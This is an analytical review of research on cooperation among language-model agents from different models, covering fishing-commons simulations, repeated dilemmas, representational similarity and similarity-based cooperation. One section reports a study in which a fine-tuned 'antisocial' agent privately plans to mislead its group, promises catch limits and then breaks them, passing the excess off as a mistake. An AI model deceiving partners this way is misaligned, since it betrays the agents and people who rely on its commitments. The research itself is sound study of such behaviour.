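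The printed conversation suggests that the DeepSeek-V3 group survived despite its agreement. The lake held only 80 tonnes, but the agent that defended the 10-tonne limit argued as if it were full, claiming that the group would leave 50 tonnes, which would double to 100. One DeepSeek-V3 agent then took 6 tonnes instead of the agreed 10, and the group must have made further cuts later, because the stock was still falling.

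Self-play could not have revealed this difference, because neither model's agents had to respond to overfishing by others. Every GPT-4-turbo agent in a single-model group caught exactly 120 tonnes over the year, or 10 a month, so the lake was full at the start of every month. DeepSeek-V3 agents caught 119.4 tonnes on average, so their lake was almost always full too.

Caution can also protect a group. In the same experiments, GPT-4o agents fishing without other models lasted 12 months while catching only about 6 tonnes each a month. Curvo and colleagues did not test four GPT-4o agents with one GPT-4o-mini agent, but if the four fished at that rate from the start and the fifth took 20 tonnes, the total would be about 44 tonnes, which a full lake can replace. The group would survive without any agent having to persuade another, but it would leave a lot of fish uncaught in ordinary months.

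### How strong the evidence is

Curvo and colleagues write that they ran each new experiment five times, but the results imply three runs. The average of five whole numbers of months must be a multiple of 0.2, but 3.7, 6.3 and 1.3 are not. The text also describes exactly three runs of the group with two GPT-4o-mini agents. With so few runs, we can conclude almost nothing from the −1.3 for that group. If the run that ended after 4 months had lasted the full year, M would have been +1.4.

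The results for the other groups are more consistent from run to run, but these groups all combine a strong player with a weak one. The agents differ both in their model and in how well they understand the game, so the experiment can't separate the effect of diversity from that of incompetence. A mixture of DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4-turbo would do this better. Groups of either model alone last 12 months, so any shortfall would have to come from the combination. More runs would also be cheap. A run cost about 8 cents with DeepSeek-V3 and 14 cents with GPT-4o-mini, although a GPT-4-turbo run cost $6.60.

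The models are also old, and the weak partner may no longer be typical. Silverio and colleagues found that some newer small models sustain the lake alone, including a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. In another replication, *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025) found that models trained for reasoning do better than general models of similar size. In their abstracts, the two teams list new models and new prompts as extensions, but not mixed groups. If most models now last 12 months alone, experiments on the standard lake can show that mixing does harm or makes no difference, but not that it helps, because the weighted average is already at the maximum.

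### The same problem with trash

A model's apparent weakness also depends on the story used to present the game. Curvo and colleagues rewrote the fishing game as a shared house in which trash piles up. The agents must spend time taking it out, and the house becomes unlivable if the trash reaches 100 units. They describe the two versions as mathematically equivalent. Yet GPT-4o-mini, which empties the lake in a month, lasted all 12 months in every run of the trash version. Of the eleven models that played both versions alone, three always lasted the year in the fishing version, compared with eight in the trash version.

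Curvo and colleagues suggest that the cause is loss aversion, the tendency to care more about avoiding a loss than making an equal gain. They also point out that agents in the house discussed taking turns, as people do with chores, while agents at the lake did not. But there may be a simpler reason. A model that tends to pick large numbers would seem greedy when it takes too many fish and public-spirited when it takes out plenty of trash.

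The size of M, and even its possible sign, therefore depends on the wording. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini each score 12 alone in the trash version, so their weighted average is 12 and mixing them could not produce a positive M. In the lake version, the same two models produced an M of +2.2 when mixed in one proportion and −4.4 in another. Curvo and colleagues ran mixed groups only in the lake version.

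### An agent that agrees and then overfishes

GPT-4o-mini overfished once and then accepted the limit, whereas Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, tested an agent that accepts the limit but breaks it. They trained copies of one model, Qwen3-32B, on invented news articles, research papers and forum threads about the people who use AI. Copies trained on documents in which most users want to help others are called prosocial here, and copies trained on documents in which most users want to exploit others are called antisocial. Because all copies share a base model and score similarly on general benchmarks, this is a borderline case of a mixed-model population. But it comes closer than the DeepSeek-V3 mixtures to changing an agent's disposition without changing its ability.

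Groups of five untrained reference agents lasted 12.0 months, groups of five prosocial agents lasted 9.3 months, and groups of five antisocial agents lasted 1.1 months. Kumar and colleagues then replaced one of the five reference agents with a trained one and ran each combination 15 times.

| Group | Survival time (months) | Runs that lasted the year | Mixing effect M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 reference, 1 prosocial | 11.7 | 14 of 15 | +0.2 |
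| 4 reference, 1 antisocial | 3.7 | 0 of 15 | −6.1 |

The −6.1 matches the result for GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o-mini but has a different cause. In the first month, the antisocial agent took 23 tonnes on average, while the others took 10. In every run, its private notes from that month included a plan to mislead the group. After promising a limit, it exceeded that limit the next month 82 per cent of the time. In one run it took 30 tonnes, agreed to take 10, and then took 12, after noting privately that it could pass off such a small excess as a mistake. It apologised and did the same thing again, and the lake collapsed in the fourth month. GovSim has no mechanism for enforcing agents' promises, whereas some experiments add contracts and other formal rules.

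Kumar and colleagues also trained a copy on writing about AI systems that turn against people. Groups of five agents using this copy collapsed in every run, as did groups of five antisocial agents. But when one agent using this copy joined four reference agents, 5 of 15 groups lasted the year, compared with none when the fifth agent was antisocial. Agents using this copy rarely planned to deceive anyone and often described their own catch as cooperative. Like DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4-turbo, the two copies had similar results in single-model groups but behaved differently in mixed ones.

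The results depend partly on the base model. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the work with OLMo-3.1-32B, one antisocial agent again did damage, but the untrained OLMo groups collapsed half the time even without one.

An agent can harm a group even when it runs on the same model as the other members. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents fish for three months, then added a fifth GPT-4o agent told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. Across the three scenarios, survival time fell from 9.3 to 6.6 months, although in some runs the original agents persuaded the newcomer to catch less. Because all five agents ran on the same model, the fall comes from the instructions. In real deployments, different users give their agents different goals, so a study that attributed every failure of a mixed group to the mix of models could easily be wrong.

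### Newer models and other shared resources

Several recent commons studies use only one model per group. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses GovSim to test how relationships between agents affect cooperation. It runs each group on a single model so that differences in ability cannot lead some agents to dominate, defer to or exploit others. This makes sense for that study, but in a mixed group such differences could greatly help or harm cooperation.

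*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) put four copies of one model in charge of households that share an energy reserve. The agents could not talk or see one another's withdrawals. GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all preserved the reserve when energy was plentiful and drained it when energy was scarce. In the scarcest condition, early requests averaged 1.21 times the maximum amount the reserve could replace. Since these 2026 models all fail under scarcity in single-model groups, this setup would be better than the standard lake for testing whether mixing models helps.

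*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes some fishing societies as mixed because they combine agents given altruistic instructions with agents given selfish ones, but every agent in a society runs on the same model. Agents in the game need to eat, so they can starve by fishing too little as well as destroy the stock by fishing too much. A group that combined overly cautious and overly greedy models might therefore do better than a group of either kind alone. In the paper's simulations with simple programmed agents, mixed populations of altruists and selfish agents lasted longest when fish grew back quickly, but mixed language-model societies showed no such consistent advantage.

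The largest set of truly mixed groups comes from the collective-risk experiments in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*. They combine every pair of five 2026 models in every proportion, with 30 games for each combination. Six players start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a pot in each of ten rounds. If the pot ends below 120 units, the players risk losing everything they have kept. The group reaches the 120-unit target exactly if everyone contributes 2 units in every round. Players see all past contributions but can't talk.

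In single-model groups, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.20 agents reached the target in every game. Gemini agents contributed 2 units in almost every round, which left nothing to spare, while Grok agents contributed far more than they needed to. Groups of Qwen3-235B agents reached the target in only 2 per cent of games, because they typically contributed 2 units each in the first nine rounds and nothing in the last.

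When one Qwen agent joined five Gemini agents, they reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. The weighted average is about 84 per cent, so M is about −47 percentage points. Groups of Grok agents could still reach the target with a Qwen agent, since they had already been contributing more than enough. Even one Grok agent with five Qwen agents reached it in most games, although their weighted average is only about 18 per cent. Gemini and Grok both had perfect scores in single-model groups but very different results with Qwen, just as DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4-turbo had with a shared weak partner. This comparison used ten times as many runs and no conversation. The sign of M depends largely on whether the group contributes enough extra to cover a member who falls short.

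Because Grok was generous, it earned less than every model it played with. Most of the other models contributed less when the group had more Grok agents. In a group with five Grok agents, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed about 10 units over the whole game instead of its usual 20.

*OpenSocialJax* (2026) gives each of five agents a different model. In one game, apples grow only if someone cleans a river. Claude Opus 5.5 did a growing share of the cleaning, and the mixed group collected more apples than any single-model group except Claude's. In the other game, the agents share an orchard that they can exhaust by picking too much. The orchard lasted far longer with a group of Claude agents than with any other single-model group, but the mixed group used it up as quickly as single-model groups of the other four models did. If the mixed group's orchard lasted about as long as those four groups' average,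 M is about minus one-fifth of Claude's lead over that average.

The two games plausibly differ because one agent can clean a river for everybody, while the other four agents can pick any fruit that one agent leaves on the trees. GovSim's lake is more like the orchard. An agent that gives up its whole share of 10 tonnes can make up for at most one partner that takes 20.

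## Pairs of different models compared with pairs of the same model

Pairs are easier to interpret than groups, because one extra greedy member can't push a pair over a threshold, and researchers can feasibly test every combination. Affonso's cross-play among 16 models was part of a larger study of 38 games and 25 models from seven developers.

### How widely models differ

Ten of the 38 games test cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. GPT-5 Nano had the lowest cooperation rate, at 1.5 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest, at 71.5 per cent. The models differed much less in games where players gain by coordinating their choices, with scores between 0.62 and 0.85, so GPT-5 Nano's low cooperation rate probably doesn't come from a general failure to understand games.

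Affonso calls the developer the main predictor of cooperation. This fits Anthropic's four larger models, which cooperated between 69.0 and 71.5 per cent of the time, but OpenAI's eight models ranged from 1.5 to 53.7 per cent. GPT-4o Mini (50.3 per cent) was far closer to Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash (49.4 per cent) than to GPT-5 Nano, so cooperation rates can differ more between two models from the same developer than between models from rival developers.

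Cooperation also changed from one version to the next, in opposite directions at OpenAI and Google.

| Model line | Cooperation rate of successive versions (per cent) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Mini | GPT-4o: 50.3; GPT-4.1: 38.5; GPT-5: 6.3 |
| OpenAI Nano | GPT-4.1: 15.1; GPT-5: 1.5 |
| Google Flash | Gemini 2.0: 8.3; Gemini 2.5: 28.5; Gemini 3: 56.8 |

These trends may not continue. Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated only 35.7 per cent of the time, compared with 56.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Affonso overstates one of the changes, warning that a company moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often. By the paper's figures, cooperation fell by a factor of eight and defection nearly doubled. Even so, an upgrade can turn a single-model population into a mixed one. If two users both have agents on GPT-4o Mini and one switches to GPT-5 Mini, a cooperative pair may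 become one in which one agent cooperates much more than the other.

The gap between cheap and expensive models is harder to interpret because the two groups faced different opponents. The nine more expensive models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only against simple programs, such as one that always defects. The 16 cheaper models played against these programs and one another. After the first round, Opus 4.6 responded to a cooperative move 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5.

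If Haiku had met as much cooperation as Opus and had responded to each kind of move as it actually did, its cooperation rate after the first round would have been about 51 per cent instead of 37. Opus's rate was 68 per cent, so nearly half of the gap would disappear. The correction is rough, because some of the programs copy their opponent's moves, so Haiku's own defections will have caused some of the defections it met. But it makes Affonso's suggestion that cooperation rises with a model's capability less convincing.

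### How models respond to a partner's last move

Affonso also measured how often each model cooperated after its partner had cooperated and after its partner had defected, because an average cooperation rate is little help in predicting what a model will do with a particular partner. Most of the models cooperated much more often after their partner had cooperated, but a few defected almost regardless of what their partner had done.

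| Type | Example | Cooperates after cooperation (per cent) | Cooperates after defection (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict reciprocator | Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Grudge-holder | Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6 | 0.3 |
| Unconditional defector | GPT-5 Nano | 2.1 | 1.0 |

The evidence does not justify the name "grudge-holder". Affonso applies it to reciprocators that cooperate after fewer than 3 per cent of defections, and compares them to a player that never cooperates again once its partner has defected. But a player that copies its partner's last move would also never cooperate straight after a defection, and it would cooperate again once its partner did. Identifying a grudge would require checking whether the model keeps defecting after its partner has gone back to cooperating. Affonso also applies the label inconsistently, because GPT-4.1 cooperated after only 1.5 per cent of defections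 but is listed among the strict reciprocators.

Models also differ in the last round, when a partner can no longer retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54 per cent of the time in round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56 per cent of the time in round nine and 57 per cent in round ten. These two models never met, but if both cooperated for nine rounds and only Gemini defected in the tenth, Gemini would earn 32 points and Claude 27. Two Claude agents that cooperated throughout would earn 60 points between them, and two Gemini agents that both defected only in the last round would earn 56. Claude would therefore earn three points fewer with Gemini than with another Claude, but the mixed pair's total of 59 would be slightly above the same-model pairs' average of 58.

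### What happens when a reciprocator meets a defector

The loss is much larger when one model reciprocates and the other defects from the start. The tit-for-tat agent cooperates first and then copies its partner, while the other agent always defects. Over ten rounds with the 5, 3, 1, 0 payoffs, they score as follows.

| Pair | Points for each player | Average per player |
|---|---|---|
| Two tit-for-tat players | 30 and 30 | 30 |
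| Two defectors | 10 and 10 | 10 |
| One of each | 9 (tit-for-tat) and 14 (defector) | 11.5 |

In the mixed pair, the tit-for-tat player gets nothing in the first round while the defector gets 5. Both then defect for nine rounds and earn 1 point each time. If mixing made no difference, the average would be 20, halfway between 30 and 10. The actual average is 11.5, so M is −8.5 points per player.

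Each player follows the same rule whether its partner is the other model or a copy of itself. The loss arises because tit-for-tat earns a lot only when its partner also cooperates. The tit-for-tat player earns 21 points less than it would with a copy of itself, while the defector earns 4 points more than it would with a copy of itself. The developer of the defecting model would therefore see no sign of the loss in its own agent's score.

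Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano come close to these two rules, and both took part in the cross-play. The plan was for each pair of models to play each game five times. Affonso plots each model's cooperation rate with copies of itself against its average rate with the other 15 models. Most models cooperated with other models about as often as with copies of themselves, or less often.

This plot contains the average mixing effect, even though Affonso doesn't calculate it. Let cᵢⱼ be the rate at which model i cooperates with model j, and sᵢ the rate at which it cooperates with a copy of itself. For one mixed pair,

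M = ½[(cᵢⱼ − sᵢ) + (cⱼᵢ − sⱼ)]

The average M over all 120 mixed pairs equals the average, over the 16 models, of the cross-play rate minus the self-play rate, because every model appears in the same number of mixed pairs. Most models lie near or below the line on the chart where the two rates are equal, so the average M is probably negative. Its size is uncertain because the chart comes without a list of values.

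The number of games is also unclear. Affonso gives 54,560 for the 16 cheaper models and about 3,300 for the other nine, but a total of only 51,906. The counts for individual models add up to 51,906, with 47,969 for the cheaper models and 3,937 for the others. Affonso's 54,560 may be the number of games planned, in which case some pairs played fewer than five. Even five games is a small sample if a pair tends to cooperate throughout a game or not at all, because one game can then change the pair's cooperation rate by 20 percentage points.

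The prompts describe the partner only as another player and show the moves so far, so a model's first move can't depend on whether the partner is a copy of itself. After that, its only evidence about the partner is the partner's moves. A model that cooperates less with GPT-5 Nano than with a copy of itself is therefore almost certainly reacting to GPT-5 Nano's moves.

### Do models that process text alike cooperate more?

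Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, propose a different reason why mixed pairs might do worse. They tested whether two models do better together when they represent text in similar ways internally. Their 23 models, which have between 1 and 72 billion parameters, form 276 pairs, including 23 that pair a model with a copy of itself. The models had to have published weights because the method uses their internal activations, the numbers that a model's layers compute as it processes text.

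The main version of their measure starts with 1,000 passages from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Potter and colleagues gave the same passages to each model and recorded the activations in every layer at the end of each passage. They then compared the models with a method called centered kernel alignment, or CKA. For one layer of the first model, the method builds a table K of how alike the activations are for every two passages. It builds a table L in the same way for a layer of the second model. After centring both tables so that their average entry is zero, it calculates

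CKA = Σ KL / √(Σ K² × Σ L²)

where each sum runs over all the entries in the tables. The result is near 1 if the two layers treat the same passages as alike, and near 0 if their patterns are unrelated. A pair's score is the average over every combination of a layer from one model and a layer from the other. Even a model paired with itself scores below 1, because its early layers differ from its late ones. The highest score was 0.92, for Microsoft's Phi-4 with itself. The lowest was 0.106, for two sizes of Google's Gemma 3, so models from the same family can differ greatly by this measure.

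Each pair then played four games that Potter and colleagues count as cooperative, but only one of these is a social dilemma.

- In the public goods game, two players start with $100 each and decide how much to put in a pot, which grows by 30 per cent and is then split equally. This is a social dilemma, because a contributed dollar returns only 65 cents to the player who gave it. The players do this five times, carrying their money over.
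- In word guessing, one player picks a word and gives a one-word hint, and the other tries to guess the word. This is a shared task, since neither player can gain by letting the other down.
- In divide-a-dollar, both players name the share they want, and neither gets anything if the two demands add up to more than a dollar. This is a bargaining game in which greed can backfire on the greedy player immediately.
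- In a number game known as the Keynesian beauty contest, players score more the closer they come to two-thirds of the average of both numbers. Doing well requires predicting the partner, with no sacrifice for the partner's benefit.

Similar pairs did better in all four. The table applies the published estimates to the lowest and highest similarity scores.

| Game | Outcome at lowest similarity | Outcome at highest similarity | Best joint outcome |
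|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods (final dollars per player) | 154 | 197 | 371 |
| Word guessing (correct out of 26) | 9.0 | 14.8 | 26 |
| Divide-a-dollar (dollars per player over five rounds) | 1.52 | 1.87 | 2.50 |
| Number game (points per player over five rounds) | 421 | 436 | 500 |

In the public goods game, the two results correspond to players contributing about 30 per cent and 48 per cent of their money in every round. The difference is substantial, but even the most similar pairs fall far short of full cooperation.

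The other four of the eight tasks measure novelty. Two models brainstorm separately, read each other's ideas, and then each write a haiku, a story, a short biography or an answer about the best thing about a holiday. Pairs of similar models produced less varied work, most clearly in the haiku task, where the most similar pair would produce nearly three fewer distinct poems out of ten than the least similar pair. In the story task, the drop in variety was small enough to be due to chance. Potter and colleagues found no clear relationship between similarity and quality. A company might therefore want different models in a team that generates ideas, even if those models are worse at guessing each other's words.

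### Other explanations for the similarity result

Some models do well with almost any partner, so a simple comparison of pairs would be misleading. Potter and colleagues fitted the equation

Yᵢⱼ = α + β × CKAᵢⱼ + uᵢ + vⱼ + εᵢⱼ

where Y is the outcome for models i and j, and u and v adjust for how well each model does in general. The slope β shows how the outcome changes with similarity after these adjustments, and ε is what remains unexplained.

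Potter and colleagues also checked whether the benefit of similarity came from equal ability. Controlling for the gap between two models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, barely changed the public goods result: β fell from 51.8 to 48.8 dollars. With the same control, the link with similarity in the number game was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.064). In a test that combined the four games, similarity still mattered after controls for differences in size, shared model family, shared tokenizer (the component that splits text into pieces) and whether the two models were identical. When they repeated the games with less randomness in the models' answers, being identical made no detectable difference beyond the similarity score. The combined test mixes a social dilemma with shared tasks, so it doesn't show that the public goods result survives all of these controls by itself.

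A bigger problem is that the equation only adds the adjustments u and v together. In the tit-for-tat example, adding each player's general tendency would predict an average of 20 points for the mixed pair, but the true average is 11.5. If models with similar activations also tend to have similar dispositions, as a model and its copy certainly do, part of this shortfall will show up as an effect of similarity. β could therefore be positive even if internal similarity did nothing to help the players cooperate.

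Potter and colleagues tested whether similar behaviour explained the result by controlling for the gap between the two players' choices. In the public goods game, similarity still predicted the outcome and the gap did not. But the gap is a poor measure of disposition. The tit-for-tat player and the defector make different choices in only one round out of ten, because the tit-for-tat player defects from the second round on. The gap between them is therefore small, although their dispositions are opposite and their cooperation has collapsed. A better control would measure each model's disposition separately, for example by having it play against a fixed set of programs, as Affonso did.

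A sample game shows how two reciprocating models can fail to match each other's contributions. Llama 3.3 70B first contributed $50 and Gemma 3 12B contributed $20. In the next round, Llama cut its contribution to $25 and Gemma raised its to $45. Each had moved towards the other's previous choice, and the total stayed at $70. Two copies that started with equal contributions would not have had this problem. The players also read each other's reasoning between rounds, so persuasion may affect contributions, and a model might recognise a familiar way of thinking. Experiments that tell agents how alike they are can test the effect of recognition more directly.

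Potter and colleagues also calculated similarity separately for the early, middle and late thirds of the models' layers. The early layers had the steepest slope, with a β of 73 dollars in the public goods game, compared with 33 for the middle layers and 30 for the late ones. The researchers suggest that a shared grasp of basic word meanings is central to cooperation. But the slope measures the change per unit of similarity, so it could be steeper for the early layers only because their similarity scores vary less from pair to pair.

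Dividing each slope by its standard error gives a fairer comparison. In the public goods game, the ratios are 5.0 for the early layers, 4.3 for the middle and 4.6 for the late. In word guessing, they are 7.8, 7.9 and 7.6. All three parts of the model predict the outcome about equally well, so there is little reason to single out basic word meanings.

A smaller study, *Neural Synchrony Between Socially Interacting Language Models* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), tested how well one model's activations predict its partner's at the next turn in role-played social situations, which is closer to measuring coordination during a conversation. Across 21 pairs of six older models, pairs with better prediction tended to perform better socially. The link held after controlling for the models' skill at following instructions and handling long texts. The role-plays include negotiation and competition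 as well as working together, so the result concerns general social skill more than restraint in a dilemma.

### Shared tasks without temptation

A game in which all players share one score can help to separate the effects of dissimilarity from those of disposition, because no player can gain by hurting a teammate. Word guessing is such a game, and one sample round shows how dissimilarity can hurt. Falcon3-10B chose "moon" and gave the hint "night". OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which also had the first letter, M, guessed "midnight". When GPT-OSS-20B played with a copy of itself, it chose "mystery" and gave the hint "puzzle", and the copy guessed correctly. Both hints were reasonable, but a copy is more likely than a different model to make the same association. Shared associations can therefore explain the large benefit of similarity in this game without any appeal to goodwill.

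The result was different in the card game Hanabi, where players see everyone's cards except their own and use a limited supply of hints about colours and numbers to help one another play cards in the right order. The team gets a single score of up to 25. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of two to five agents running OpenAI's o4-mini, xAI's Grok 3 Mini or both, with each agent keeping its own notes about the game. Teams using only o4-mini averaged 11.3 points, teams using only Grok averaged 14.9, and teams with one Grok agent and the rest on o4-mini scored in between.

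Ramesh and colleagues report a gain of about 1.7 points when Grok took a fifth of the turns. The two models were 3.6 points apart on average. If that gap also held in five-player games, the weighted average would predict a gain of only 0.7 points, and M would be about +1 point. Ramesh and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because they tested only one pair of models, and it is too limited to show a real benefit from mixing. But it does not suggest that mixing models hurt the team.

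Some older Hanabi programs, trained by reinforcement learning (practice with rewards for good results), scored about 24 out of 25 when paired with copies of themselves but far lower with unfamiliar partners. This is probably because copies that practise together develop private conventions, such as a hint that means "play your newest card", which an outsider can't know. General language models learn from largely overlapping human text, so they may share more conventions from the start.

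This advantage could disappear if developers train language models heavily against copies of themselves. Ramesh and colleagues improved a small model with reinforcement learning on recorded Hanabi decisions and suggest self-play as a next step. Pairing the self-play-trained model with models from other developers would show whether self-play had made it harder to work with.

### How much of the penalty comes from disposition

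In repeated prisoner's dilemmas between agents that don't know whom they face, disposition can explain the whole penalty. A model that reciprocates does well with a copy of itself and badly with a defector, and this difference alone makes M strongly negative. Dissimilarity has its clearest effect in word guessing, where it causes misunderstanding between players with the same goal. The Hanabi result suggests that even this effect depends on the task. In the public goods game of Potter and colleagues, disposition and dissimilarity could both contribute, and the analysis can't separate their effects.

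Affonso's published data could help separate the effect of different underlying models from the effect of different dispositions. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 Mini come from different developers but have similar dispositions. Haiku cooperated 69 per cent of the time after cooperation and 5 per cent after defection, while GPT-4.1 Mini did so 63 and 6 per cent of the time. Both took part in the full cross-play. If they cooperate with each other about as often as with copies of themselves, having different underlying models does little to reduce cooperation in these games. If they cooperate much less, they must differ in some way that their responses to the last move don't capture, such as how they open the game or how long they take to cooperate again after a defection.

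## Cooperation that depends on recognising a similar agent

The models in Affonso's games could not know at the start whether they were playing a copy of themselves. An agent that knows it is playing a copy may have a reason to cooperate even in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where nobody can retaliate. Philosophers disagree about whether this reason is good, and several recent experiments test whether language models act on it.

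### The case for cooperating with a copy

Suppose two copies of a model read the same description of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with the 5, 3, 1, 0 payoffs, and the model always answers the same prompt in the same way. Then either both copies cooperate and earn 3 each, or both defect and earn 1 each. A copy that understands this can reason that if it cooperates, its partner will have cooperated too. Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality. It fits evidential decision theory, which recommends the action with the highest expected payoff given that the agent takes it.

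Causal decision theory evaluates an action only by its effects. The copies choose separately, so neither choice affects the other, and defecting earns a player 1 or 2 points more whatever its partner does. Defenders of this view point to cases where it seems foolish to choose an action because it is evidence of a good outcome. If a gene caused both cancer and a taste for smoking, and smoking itself were harmless, quitting would be evidence that you lacked the gene but would not reduce your risk of cancer.

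Evidential theorists reply that copies who follow their theory earn three times as much as copies who follow causal decision theory. Causal theorists accept this, but add that each copy could have earned 5 points instead of 3 by defecting, given what its partner did. Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, treats the copies' choices as outputs of a single procedure, so an agent that decides the procedure's output decides both choices. On this view, the copies differ from the smoker because the reasoning itself links their choices.

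Similarity alone doesn't favour cooperation. Two copies that accept the causal argument will both defect, and each will correctly predict that the other does.

### A rule that even a causal reasoner can accept

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows how similarity can lead to cooperation without settling this dispute. Earlier theorists had shown that programs can cooperate in a one-shot dilemma if they can read each other's source code, but agents rarely have such full access. In the paper's setting, agents see only a single number measuring how similar they are. Each player submits a policy, a rule that turns this number into a move, and the number depends on the two policies.

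For example, suppose both players submit the rule "cooperate if the difference between us is below 0.1, otherwise defect". The difference is zero, so both cooperate and earn 3 points each. If one player submits "always defect" instead, the difference is large, so the other player's rule also defects, and the player who switched earns 1 point instead of 3. The choice of policy causes the partner's defection, so a causal reasoner also has reason to submit the cooperative rule. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that the single number allows the same cooperative outcomes as full transparency, and showed that simple machine-learning methods can learn to cooperate this way.

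The similarity score has to be reliable and relevant to the decision at hand. An agent that resembled its partner in everything except its final move could score high on a poorly designed measure and exploit the partner's trust.

### How similar is similar enough?

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, study agents that only choose a move. In their model, b is the probability that if one player changes strategy, their partner changes in the same way. (This b is unrelated to the benefit b in the donor game.) A strategy that everyone uses is an equilibrium if no player would gain by switching, assuming each partner also switches with probability b and otherwise stays put. When b is 0, this is the ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing alone. When b is 1, the players are exact copies, and only a strategy that is best when everyone follows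 it can be an equilibrium.

Take two players who both cooperate under the 5, 3, 1, 0 payoffs. A player who stays put earns 3. A player who switches to defection earns 1 if the partner switches too and 5 if not. Cooperation therefore holds if

3 ≥ b × 1 + (1 − b) × 5, which means b ≥ 1/2

This calculation assumes that players switch to always defecting. The definition also lets them switch to defecting occasionally, which is more tempting because two rare defections seldom coincide. A player gains 2 points from each of its own defections and loses 3 from each of its partner's. The partner defects b times as often as the player does, on average, so occasional defection brings no net gain only if 3b ≥ 2. Ruling out every kind of defection therefore requires b to be at least two-thirds.

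Kundu and colleagues use the milder payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 in their experiments, which make the threshold one-half for both kinds of switch. As with reputation in the donor game, the threshold is the 1 point a player gives up by cooperating divided by the 2 points the partner gains.

A causal decision theorist would reject this equilibrium because it requires players to treat a correlation as influence. Kundu and colleagues offer it mainly as a description of how language models behave, and leave open whether an ideally rational agent would follow it.

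### Why larger groups are harder

If each of the other n − 1 members of a group has an independent probability b of switching when I do, the probability that they all switch is b^(n−1). This shrinks quickly as the group grows.

| Group size | Chance that all others switch, b = 0.9 | Chance that all others switch, b = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| 12 | 0.31 | 0.90 |
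| 64 | 0.001 | 0.53 |

Kundu and colleagues prove that a player's equilibrium payoff is at most R(1 − b^(n−1)) below what the best common strategy would give, where n is the number of players and R is the gap between the highest and lowest possible payoffs. When b is 0.9, the maximum shortfall is a tenth of R for two players and almost all of R for 64.

How much this matters depends on whether the group needs everyone to contribute. Suppose each member of a group of n can contribute 1 point, and everyone receives 3 points if all contribute and nothing otherwise. If nobody is contributing yet, a member who starts gains 3b^(n−1) − 1 points on average, where b is the probability that each other member independently starts too. With b at 0.8, the average gain is positive in groups of up to five and negative in larger ones.

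In the three-player public goods game, by contrast, each contribution helps even if the others don't contribute. A contributed point returns half a point to its owner, and each partner who follows adds another half, so a contributor at least breaks even on average if 0.5 + 2 × 0.5b ≥ 1, or b ≥ 1/2. If the pot still grows by half in larger groups, the required similarity never exceeds two-thirds. The b^(n−1) term therefore limits what similarity can guarantee, but it doesn't show that cooperation must fail in a large group.

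### What nine models did with a similarity score

In their main experiment, Kundu and colleagues gave each model the rules of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and told it to maximise its own points. The prompt then added a "twist", which was that the other agent's decision-making was X per cent similar to the model's own, meaning that the two reason and reach conclusions alike to that degree. The researchers varied X from 0 to 100 in steps of ten and collected ten answers for each decision.

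Without any mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection at every similarity score. Six models always defected at a stated similarity of 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100 per cent: Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. They reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often, 70 per cent of the time, when the stated similarity was 80 per cent, and stopped cooperating at higher scores.

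The models' written reasoning helps to explain these patterns. Many models treated the similarity score as the probability that the partner would make the same choice, and used it to calculate expected payoffs. They also had to guess what the partner would do otherwise. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff above 50 per cent similarity if the partner would otherwise always defect, but only above 75 per cent if it would otherwise do the opposite of what the model does. Both assumptions appear in the transcripts, though the second is rarer, and the difference may account for some of the spread.

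GPT-5.4 mini used the causal argument even at 100 per cent, reasoning that defecting is better whatever the other agent does, so both will defect. Claude Haiku switched between the two ways of reasoning. In one answer at 80 per cent, it calculated 1.6 points for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting, so it cooperated. In an answer at 100 per cent, it argued that identical reasoners would both see that defecting dominates. Telling Haiku that its partner was an exact copy seems to have made it more confident that both would defect.

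Two further tests suggest that the models were responding to incentives. When Kundu and colleagues increased the benefit of cooperation so that the theoretical threshold fell to 20 or 10 per cent, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma almost always cooperated once scores reached 10 to 30 per cent. When Gemini reasoned at greater length, it switched sharply to cooperation at about 50 per cent, the theoretical threshold for the standard payoffs. The agents cooperated because they thought it would earn them more, and their transcripts showed little concern for the partner's payoff.

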